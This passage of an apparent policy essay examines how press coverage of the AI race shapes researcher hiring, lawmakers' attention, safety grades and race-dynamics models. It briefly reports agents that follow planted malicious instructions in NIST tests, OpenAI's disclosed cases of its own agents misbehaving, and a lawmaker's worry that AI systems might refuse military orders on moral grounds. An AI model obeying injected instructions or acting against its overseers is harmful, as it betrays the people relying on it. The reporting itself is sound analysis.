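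Janeway himself thinks bubbles do much more harm when banks finance them, because lenders' losses spread to the rest of the economy. Mills reported that Anthropic has $518 billion of future cloud, computing and infrastructure obligations, and Deutscher put OpenAI's commitments for chips and data centres at more than $665 billion. Chips also become outdated within years, whereas a railway can last a century, so a failed AI boom might leave less behind.

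### Why researchers moved

Researchers are scarcer than money, and if headlines influence where they work, the effects could last longer. In May 2025 the venture firm SignalFire, which tracks careers through online profiles, published figures on how many of each lab's employees were still there at the end of their second year.

| Employer | Staff remaining after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
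| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. These figures do not match press coverage at the time, when most journalists treated OpenAI as the leader and Google as a laggard, and Anthropic received little coverage. If anything, Anthropic's staff seem to have known something about their employer before the press did. Other factors also affect the figures. For example, DeepMind bars some departing staff in Britain from joining a rival for up to a year, which makes leaving less attractive.

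Meta's hiring drive in the summer of 2025 tested whether pay could overcome a bad reputation. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed people that April. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new AI group. Altman said that Meta was offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people had received such offers. By August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers. *Wired* reported that at least three of the new group had resigned within weeks, two of them to return to OpenAI.

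Pay evidently persuaded most of them, and Meta's next major model regained most of the lost ground. Being seen as a laggard may therefore raise a lab's wage bill more than it reduces the number of researchers it can hire. A lab with a poor reputation has to pay extra to hire, and a small lab could not afford what Meta paid.

The effect of a lab's mission on researchers' choices is harder to measure. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that many of his staff had turned Meta down because they believed in the company's purpose, but he had an interest in saying so. Staff also had financial reasons to stay. Anthropic's valuation rose eightfold between September 2025 and its listing, so employees who left early and gave up shares lost a great deal of money.

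Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) compares the competing job offers that individual young biologists received, so talent is the same across each person's offers. Companies that let scientists publish their research offered about 25% less, which suggests that scientists give up substantial pay for work they value. Comparing AI researchers' competing offers from a lab that journalists call the leader and one they call a laggard would show how much the label is worth, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

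### Universities and safety groups

Universities were losing AI researchers to companies long before journalists began ranking labs. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023) found in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* that about 70% of people completing AI doctorates in North America went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. Companies built 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. Pay and computing power explain this shift well enough, and most of it happened before ChatGPT was released.

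New labs with no products have raised large sums when their founders were famous. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024 to work only on safe AI, raised $2 billion at a valuation of $32 billion in April 2025. Investors were paying for Sutskever's reputation, much as investors in the AngelList experiment responded to founders.

Funding for safety research outside the labs is tiny compared with investment in the labs. In 2025 the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy offered $40 million for technical safety research, and Britain's AI Security Institute started a £15 million fund for alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. Together these equal about one two-thousandth of OpenAI's March 2026 round. The money comes from different people with different aims, so the gap does not show that headlines about the AI race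 took anything away from safety groups. Safety groups are more likely to lose out in hiring, because a small group that cannot match a lab's pay has to find researchers who will accept much less.

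## What lawmakers and regulators paid attention to

Legislators and regulators can give AI only a small part of their time. If they allocated it by risk, they would concentrate on the labs whose models could do the most damage and whose safeguards were weakest, and on the most widely used products. They would shift focus when new facts appeared, such as a test result, an accident or a jump in users. If they allocated it by media coverage, they would concentrate on whichever lab was in the news and lose interest when reporters did.

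Nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often legislators name each AI company in hearings, bills and debates with how often the news does. Stanford HAI's annual index counts how often legislators around the world mention AI, but not which companies they mention. Even a list of hearings is hard to compile. *Hearings*, an online tracker, covers only some committees of the US Congress, and it includes a House meeting about enlarging the Supreme Court because the subcommittee also deals with AI. The newspaper experiments of King and colleagues measured effects only on public discussion. The best evidence comes from particular episodes, and the response to DeepSeek is the most useful because officials gave reasons that others can check.

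### DeepSeek in Washington

In late January 2025 the investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase that Insurance Journal was still quoting a year later. The Soviet Union's launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 convinced many Americans that they had lost their lead in technology, and within a year Congress had created NASA and begun to pay for more science education.

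Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, said on 28 January that "China is catching up with the US on AI", according to *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty* (2025) by the law firm Mintz. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call for our industries" but said "We'll dominate everything" (NY1's *Bipartisan pair of House members move to ban DeepSeek from government devices*, 2025). Members of both parties were alarmed but disagreed about what to do (NOTUS's *China's DeepSeek AI Is Freaking Out Lawmakers*). Mintz saw no sign that Congress would speed up its work on AI.

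Government agencies moved sooner. The US Navy told its members that it was "imperative" not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", while Microsoft was already offering R1 to its cloud customers (The Cipher Brief's *China's DeepSeek Breakthrough and What It Means for National Security*). Australia and Taiwan blocked DeepSeek on government devices, and Italy banned it nationwide on privacy grounds, according to GZERO Media's *First US DeepSeek ban could be on the horizon*. In early February, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, proposed the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, citing surveillance and misinformation. Fortune's *U.S. legislators move to ban DeepSeek from government devices* (2025) compared the bill with the existing federal ban on TikTok.

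Other officials wanted to restrict China's supply of chips. FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2025) reported that John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China, asked the national security adviser to consider export controls on the chips DeepSeek relied on. In April the Commerce Department imposed new limits on Nvidia's exports, the first under this Trump administration (Mintz, 2025).

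On 16 April the House Select Committee on the CCP published its own investigation, *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), which called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security and recommended stricter export controls. The committee also announced an inquiry into Nvidia (Huot-Marchand, *US House Select Committee Report Accuses DeepSeek of Spying*, 2025). In June a bipartisan group introduced a bill to keep all Chinese AI systems out of federal agencies, and Moolenaar told a hearing that the United States was in a "new Cold War" with AI at its centre (AP).

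### What was new evidence

The device bans had the strongest basis. *A new bill would ban DeepSeek from government devices* (Confino, 2025) and the Center for Internet Security's *DeepSeek* report that the login page of DeepSeek's website contained hidden code that could send data to China Mobile, a state-owned company that US regulators had barred from the American market in 2019. A second group of experts confirmed the link, although one of them saw no data reach China Mobile. These concerns would have applied to a mediocre chatbot too, so the case for a ban did not depend on China having caught up.

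Fame did influence the timing and target of Gottheimer and LaHood's bill. DeepSeek had offered a chatbot before January 2025 without prompting a bill, and theirs named only DeepSeek although several other Chinese companies made similar products. But DeepSeek's app had just become the most downloaded in Apple's US store. That greatly increased the number of officials likely to have it on their phones, so a legislator guided by risk would also have noticed it that week.

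The evidence on chips was much more ambiguous. DeepSeek said it had trained R1's base model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips for 2.788 million chip-hours, and estimated the cost at $5.576 million by assuming a rental price of $2 an hour (Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the export rules of the time. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, thought the model raised questions about the rules and said he had ideas for changing them (Seddiq, *China's DeepSeek AI Model Triggers Urgency, Skepticism on Hill*). But researchers at NSDPI, a University of Virginia institute, argued in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that export controls can push rivals to innovate in ways that erode the American advantage.

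The belief that China was catching up could support either restricting chip sales to China or allowing them. The Trump administration reversed its April limits that summer, after Nvidia had argued that these sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

The select committee was more confident in some findings than in others. It stated as fact that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China and censors answers to suit the Chinese government. The committee thought it only "highly likely" that DeepSeek had copied American models unlawfully, and said the company "appears" to use Nvidia's advanced chips and "reportedly" had tens of thousands of restricted ones. Its estimate of the US lead came from an unnamed American AI executive, who put it at "closer to three months" than 18. That roughly matched Epoch AI's scores, which placed R1 about two months behind the trend at its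 release. But by June 2026, DeepSeek's best model was about ten months behind.

Later evidence supported concerns about DeepSeek's security more than concerns about which country leads in AI. The US standards agency NIST tested whether attackers could take over AI agents built on DeepSeek's models. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using leading American models, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*. For a government department choosing software, this result is more useful than knowing which country is ahead.

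### The distillation advisory

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. FGS Global reported that in the week after the market fall, OpenAI's chief executive, the White House adviser David Sacks and two senators all suggested that DeepSeek had distilled American models. The public had little evidence of this until February 2026. That month, Anthropic disclosed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had run over 16 million exchanges with Claude through more than 24,000 fake accounts, and OpenAI told the select committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions (Just Security).

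On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, of industrial-scale distillation. The agencies listed the American models that each company had targeted. For DeepSeek, these included four versions of Claude and five of ChatGPT (CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*). The agencies also said that DeepSeek's training cost figure left out the cost of data obtained through distillation (The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*).

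The agencies were cautious about the Chinese state's role, writing that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". A spokesman for the Chinese embassy, Liu Chang, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and none of the six companies responded to requests for comment (The Next Web). The agencies acknowledged that distillation is also common among American developers, but objected to the scale and deception of these campaigns.

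The advisory is a good example of officials responding to evidence. It covers six companies instead of only the best-known one, and gives details that the companies could dispute. It also undermines the comparison with Sputnik, because the Soviet Union put a satellite in orbit first, while a model trained on a rival's answers depends on the rival having a better model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as American labs get better at detecting distillation (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

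How much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones is still in dispute. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). American labs supplied part of the evidence, and they benefit from an explanation in which they are still the innovators. Reuters' review of more than 300 Chinese documents avoids that problem, but many of its examples are modest. In one, university researchers turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples for an Alibaba model. The review confirms that the practice is widespread, but gives little indication of how much it contributed to the best Chinese models.

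### Is there a race?

The best-known criticism of the race story, *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), came long before DeepSeek. In it, Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, by making governments fearful and cooperation harder. They also warned that an actual race would tempt developers to neglect safety, and that victory would put dangerous power in the winner's hands. In 2025, Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that the Chinese government was pushing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

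A Senate hearing in May 2025 fits their concern about rhetoric. Executives from OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD told senators how to stay ahead of China, and the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, was looking for regulations to cut. According to an AFP report in Dawn, *AI giants give Congress policy wishlist for beating China* (2025), American companies had "seized on" DeepSeek to lobby for favourable policies. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz complained that catastrophic risks were barely mentioned at the hearing (thezvi, *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*). He is a committed critic of light regulation, but two hours on how to beat China plausibly left little time to discuss what might go wrong at home.

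The view that Chinese labs are close behind is well founded. Taboga notes that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's index when it came out in July 2026. The fear that a rival will build a powerful system first also has some basis. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks for as little as $50 each. A government that had such a system before its rivals could use it to break into their computers.

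Those facts show that a small lead can matter, but someone who accepts them could want faster development, tighter chip controls or a treaty. Legislators can also worry about rivals and accidents at once. At the hearing in June 2025, Krishnamoorthi showed a clip from *The Matrix* of humans fighting a rogue AI army, then warned that China was making "an all-out push" to dominate artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches human abilities (U.S. Congress (2025)). His speech fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that concern about one danger of AI does not displace concern about another.

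By April 2026, members of a House subcommittee were raising a much wider mix of subjects. At a private roundtable, one worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, another worried about pornographic images of real people, and a third worried that AI systems might refuse on moral grounds to let US forces use lethal force (Rep. Dave Min's office's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

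### Laws that choose their targets by size

None of the main AI laws names a company, and all of them use size to determine what they cover. This is the strongest evidence that official attention does not simply follow fame.

| Law | Main test | What developers above it must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | Training used more than 10^25 operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents |
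| California's SB 53 (2025) | Training used more than 10^26 operations; the fullest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents; larger companies also publish a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | Much the same as California's after late changes, including the $500 million test | Publish safety plans, report incidents within 72 hours |

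An operation is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Models trained with more computation are generally more capable, so the test roughly measures how much damage a model could do. A developer can apply it before anyone has written an article about the model.

The thresholds miss efficient developers. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses at each step) and each token of training text. R1's base model used 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about

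6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Training the base model for R1 took a third of the computing set as the European threshold and about a thirtieth of the Californian one. The final stages that turned it into R1 added little. R1, which alarmed Congress more than any other model in 2025, would therefore have fallen below both thresholds. European officials can still designate a smaller model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its number of users. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a very large one if the computing cost more than $5 million.

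A revenue test has a different weakness, since it can miss well-funded companies that earn little. Safe Superintelligence, which raised $2 billion before it had a product, could train an enormous model without facing all of California's duties. No test of size covers the harm an ordinary chatbot can do to a vulnerable user.

Federal officials also acted on capability in the summer of 2026. The Commerce Department suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its June release, on national security grounds, because of what Anthropic's models could do to computer systems. At the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" so that officials could assess it, then released it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*). Anthropic and OpenAI had the most coverage as well as the strongest models, so we cannot fully separate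 the effects of fame and capability here, but the stated reason was specific and rested on tests.

In early December 2026, Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). MONITOR would require approval before any advanced model's release. The bills target a class of models, as the European and state laws do. None had passed, and earlier in the year the consumer group Public Citizen could fairly complain that Congress had not regulated AI in any meaningful way.

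### Safety grades and coverage

The Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, publishes the most detailed comparison of labs' safety practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. A score of 4.0 is an A. The table compares the scores with those in the *AI Safety Index* (2025) and with each company's share of AI coverage from January to June 2026, as Sanchis measured it.

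| Company | Score, July 2025 | Score, July 2026 | Grade, July 2026 | Share of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | C+ | 17% |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | 16% (Google) |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | D+ | 4% |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 0.88 | D− | – |
| Alibaba | – | 0.87 | D− | – |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | F | 6% |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | 2% |
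| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | – |

Among the six companies with a coverage figure, those with better grades tended to get more coverage, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean identical rankings). Mistral, which had the lowest grade, appeared in only 40 of the 5,653 news items that Finke and Casper collected over two years. Moonshot had even less coverage and the institute did not grade it, but later in July 2026 the company released one of the world's three best models.

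This doesn't prove that the press ignores danger. The best-known labs also have the strongest models and the most money for safety work, so coverage, capability and grades rise together. The index also rewards openness, with ten of its 37 indicators covering information sharing, so a lab that publishes little may be safer than it looks. But tests of the models themselves show a similar pattern. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that in December 2026 an independent tracker found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Anyone who used headlines to choose which labs to watch would have spent the least time on several labs with the weakest records.

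xAI is the main exception. Its score nearly halved in a year, and the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. Officials did pay attention to the company, though mostly for a different reason. In January 2026, after people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of women and children without their consent, regulators in Britain and the European Union and California's attorney general opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked it. Elon Musk, who runs the company, said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made, and the company restricted what it would do with photographs of real people. In this case officials followed harm. But it was harm that anyone on Musk's social network X could see, and a missing safety team is much less visible.

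### The cost of being open

Some of the attention to the best-graded labs comes from their own disclosures. OpenAI had published 19 cases of its own agents misbehaving by 16 October 2026, most of them from May and June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). Each batch led to another round of stories. Suppose one lab has 20 such incidents and publishes 19, while a rival has 60 and publishes two. A legislator who counts headlines will call the wrong chief executive to testify, and other labs will learn to publish less. Laws in California and New York reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to report incidents.

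In February 2026, Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. The index's reviewers nevertheless criticised the company for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Iran that killed about 120 children. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision (Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*). A reported link to so many deaths would justify scrutiny of any company, but readers of this coverage could easily miss that Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms and that Meta, Google and OpenAI had dropped earlier bans on military work.

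### Lobbying and campaigns

Labs help shape what officials hear about AI. Lobbying on AI in Washington grew by 265% in three years, according to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* (2026). Software and services companies employed 1,448 AI lobbyists in 2025, or 30% of the total, which implies about 4,800 in all. Lab lobbyists benefit from both halves of the race story, since "we are ahead" attracts customers and "China is catching up" is an argument against regulation. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' positions on legislation.

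Anthropic has asked for regulation more than its rivals have, but its critics say the rules it wants are too weak. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026).

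A month later, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories, who passed 1,000 within a week, accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited its decision in February to drop its promise to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell short. Anthropic had argued then that the world could become less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned such pledges (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)).

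One of the signatories was Max Tegmark, the MIT professor who chairs the Future of Life Institute. Four months earlier, the institute had given Anthropic a C+, the highest grade of any lab. The two judgements are compatible, because a C+ is still a poor grade. But the choice of target depended on more than safety records. Mistral, DeepSeek and xAI all had failing grades, but a campaign against any of them would have attracted far fewer reporters than one against a company about to complete the largest share listing in history.

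## Competition between labs and the effort spent on safety

Coverage could affect safety mainly through race dynamics. Game theorists have modelled how rival labs choose between speed and safety, and their models can be used to work out how a false story about the gap between two labs would affect that choice.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

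A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two labs know each other's capability and that the stronger one is ahead by Δ. If the stronger lab chooses safety s, the weaker lab can win only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth almost s − Δ to the weaker lab. Losing is worth (1 − e)s, which is the chance that the stronger lab's AI works multiplied by the value of a rival's success. The weaker lab therefore has no reason to undercut its rival as long as

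s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The stronger lab wants to win with as much safety as it can afford, because it would suffer from a disaster too, so it chooses Δ/e (or 1, if Δ is larger than e). Armstrong and colleagues reached the same result. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, derived it as a special case of a more general model, and found that the weaker lab's safety is 1 − e times the stronger lab's.

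If e is 0.5, a lead of 0.4 allows the stronger lab a safety level of 0.8, and the risk of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.1, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the risk rises to 80%. If the stronger lab kept its safety level at 0.8 with the smaller lead, the weaker lab could win with a safety level just below 0.7, which it would prefer to the 0.4 it would get from losing.

Labs learn how they compare with their rivals partly from newspapers and public rankings. Armstrong and colleagues found that even accurate information of this kind can be dangerous. In their model, each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, so the larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with cutting corners. The model's formulas give the following chances of disaster for two teams.

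| Enmity (e) | Range of capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Real labs know something about their own capability, so accurate coverage would move them from the fourth column to the fifth. That lowers the risk in the first row and raises it in the second and fourth. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams cut corners, and they seldom win, but when everyone's capability is public, even a very strong team cuts corners if its rival is close. More competitors also make a public race more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the risk in the first row rises from 42% to 67%.

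### When labs misjudge the gap

The same model can be used to work out the effect of inaccurate coverage. In the next table, e is 0.5 and each lab chooses the safety level that would be right for the gap it believes exists.

| Real lead | What the labs believe | Stronger lab's safety | Weaker lab's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Both know the truth | 0.8 | 0.4 | Stronger | 20% |
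| 0.4 | Both think it is 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Stronger | 80% |
| 0.4 | Only the stronger lab thinks it is 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Stronger | 80% |
| 0.4 | Only the weaker lab thinks it is 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | Weaker | 90% |
| 0.1 | Both know the truth | 0.2 | 0.1 | Stronger | 80% |
| 0.1 | Both think it is 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | Weaker | 60% |

In this model, a false story that the race is neck and neck quadruples the risk, even if only one lab believes it. A story that wrongly dismisses the weaker lab makes the stronger one more careful and lowers the risk, but by less than the stronger lab expects, because the weaker lab unexpectedly wins. Slightly exaggerating the lead can do harm for the same reason. If both labs think the lead is 0.15 when it is 0.1, the weaker lab wins with a safety level of 0.15 and the risk is 85%. In general, though, "neck and neck" stories do much more damage than stories that dismiss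 the weaker lab.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a historical case in which a country overestimated its rival. In the late 1950s the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". In 1961 the Americans, who had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had four. The mistaken belief helps explain why the United States hurried, but it cannot explain the whole build-up, which continued after 1961 and reached over 1,000 missiles by 1965.

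### Where the result breaks down

The model treats the real lead as fixed, but coverage may change it by shifting investment. If stories about a close race persuade investors to back the weaker lab, and the lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, the risk will be 60% even after everyone learns the truth. Stories that dismiss the weaker lab would widen the lead and make the race safer. The effect reverses if journalists call the wrong lab the leader. In the winter of 2025–26 most coverage favoured Google while OpenAI usually had the top score on Epoch's index, so any investment that followed the coverage would have narrowed the real lead.

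A dismissed lab may also become more reckless. If its investors and engineers are leaving, it could come to see losing as ruin, which in the model means a higher e. If the weaker lab's e rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the safety level that a lead of 0.4 allows the stronger lab falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and the risk rises from 20% to 50%. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found that a country lagging in a risky technology holds back if it is not very capable or only moderately hostile to the leader. But when hostility is high, a larger gap makes the race more dangerous, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work. Stories that write off the weaker lab may therefore increase the danger when the rivals are very hostile.

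Another weakness is that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues allowed for luck, making the chance of winning

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−m × gap in scores))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. If m is 6, a gap of 0.1 gives the lab with the higher score a 65% chance of winning and a gap of 0.4 gives it 92%. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is high, and in their numerical example the switch came at about 6. Below that level, labs that learn they are far apart compete less, and this outweighs the harm done when labs learn that they are close.

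The lab with the best score on Epoch's index has changed often, so a small lead in AI has not been decisive so far, and accurate coverage has probably done little harm to safety. That could change if labs start to believe that the first company to automate AI research will gain a growing lead over the others. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that people who expect rapid progress also tend to believe that a race is decisive. They point out that nuclear scientists were still publishing important results in 1940, when nobody knew how much uranium a bomb needed, but that secrecy and haste grew as success began to look certain.

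They also dropped the assumption that only the winner's safety matters, because it fits AI poorly when several labs release powerful models. If the two labs' precautions count equally and e is 0.5, each lab that does not know how capable it is chooses up to a quarter less safety than under the original assumption, because it bears the whole burden of its own precautions but shares the benefit with its rival.

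None of these models has been fitted to data, and nobody can measure e or s for a real lab. Their percentages show only the direction of an effect, which depends on how hostile the labs are and how much a small lead matters.

### The press as a check on unsafe labs

Journalists also report on how labs behave, which may lead labs to put more effort into safety. *Media and responsible AI governance* (Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) models users, developers, regulators and commentators who advise users whether to adopt an AI product. Developers pay extra to make a product safe, and commentators pay to investigate. In the model, when commentators always investigated, developers made safe products even without effective regulators, because users avoided the unsafe ones.

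Commentators in the model investigate only if it pays. Their condition is

y × p × (b + w) > cost of investigating

where y is the share of users who follow the advice, p is the chance that an uninvestigated recommendation is wrong, b is the reputation gained from being right and w is the reputation lost from being wrong. If all users follow the advice and a guess is wrong half the time, b + w must be more than twice the cost. If only half the users follow it, b + w must be more than four times the cost. When accuracy earned little and mistakes cost little, factual reporting collapsed in the model and developers became less safe.

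A follow-up left out the regulators. Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, let users choose between a careful outlet and one that guesses. Their payoffs show how accurate the careful outlet must be. If all users follow an outlet that judges products correctly with probability q, a safe developer sells with probability q and an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. Making a safe product pays only if

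(2q − 1) × value of a sale > cost of safety

If safety costs a quarter of what a sale is worth, the outlet has to be right more than 62.5% of the time to give developers a reason to be safe. If safety costs half, the outlet has to be right more than 75% of the time. An outlet that guesses is right half the time, so it gives developers no such reason.

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues cite real cases in which scrutiny worked. Google changed its AI search answers after people ridiculed its suggestion to put glue on pizza, and after a Vox investigation in 2024, OpenAI removed contract terms that stopped departing staff from criticising it. Both companies could fix these problems cheaply, but delaying its best model for three months would cost a lab much more.

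In these models, reporting on safety is beneficial, but reporting on which lab is ahead can be harmful. Coverage of only who is ahead doesn't help readers judge which labs are safe. Rankings are easier to cover, though, because anyone can look up a benchmark score, while an investigation into a lab's testing may take months and depend on staff willing to talk.

### Two code reds

Fortune (2025) recalled that Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2022, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, warned that the chatbot could threaten the future of search. Google already had its own chatbot, LaMDA, but had not released it widely. CNBC reported that month that Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, had told staff that mistakes would damage the company's reputation more than a start-up's. Three months later, Google released Bard to the public.

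Bloomberg reported in April 2023 that Google employees who tested Bard before its release had called it a "pathological liar" and asked the company not to launch it. It also reported that the executive in charge of AI governance had overruled a risk assessment that found Bard was not ready. Google replied that it was still investing in the teams that applied its AI principles. This is fairly good evidence that competition reduced caution, although it comes largely from unnamed staff.

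ChatGPT itself was probably the main reason Google became less cautious. It became popular within days, and Google could see that people were asking it questions they might have typed into a search engine. Still, fear of bad publicity had been one of Google's reasons for holding back. Once journalists began to describe the company as slow, caution also hurt its reputation, so coverage may have changed which risk worried Google's managers more.

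OpenAI declared a "code red" on 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3. Sam Altman told staff it was "a critical time for ChatGPT" and called for a "surge" to improve it, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025) listed the priorities as speed, reliability and personalisation. PPC Land reported that OpenAI postponed advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse.

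The delayed projects were all commercial. No report of the memo mentions a cut to safety work, and moving engineers from advertising to the chatbot does not by itself make a model less safe. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later, but a lab can't train a leading model in ten days, so the memo changed the release date at most.

OpenAI explained the push as a response to product competition. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference the following week that much of it was about speeding up improvement in particular areas of the models, Fortune (2025) reported. The facts largely support this. Edwards (2025), in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*, noted that Gemini 3 had beaten ChatGPT on some benchmarks as well as winning prominent praise on social media, and Gemini had gained the 200 million users over three months, mostly before Gemini 3 came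 out. Altman also warned staff of "rough vibes" and economic headwinds, according to Fortune (2025). Coverage may therefore have affected morale and fundraising, but OpenAI would have seen its users' habits changing without it.

### Shorter safety tests

The best evidence that competition has shortened safety testing also concerns OpenAI. The company announced its GPT-4o model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed tests for catastrophic risks into one week and had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

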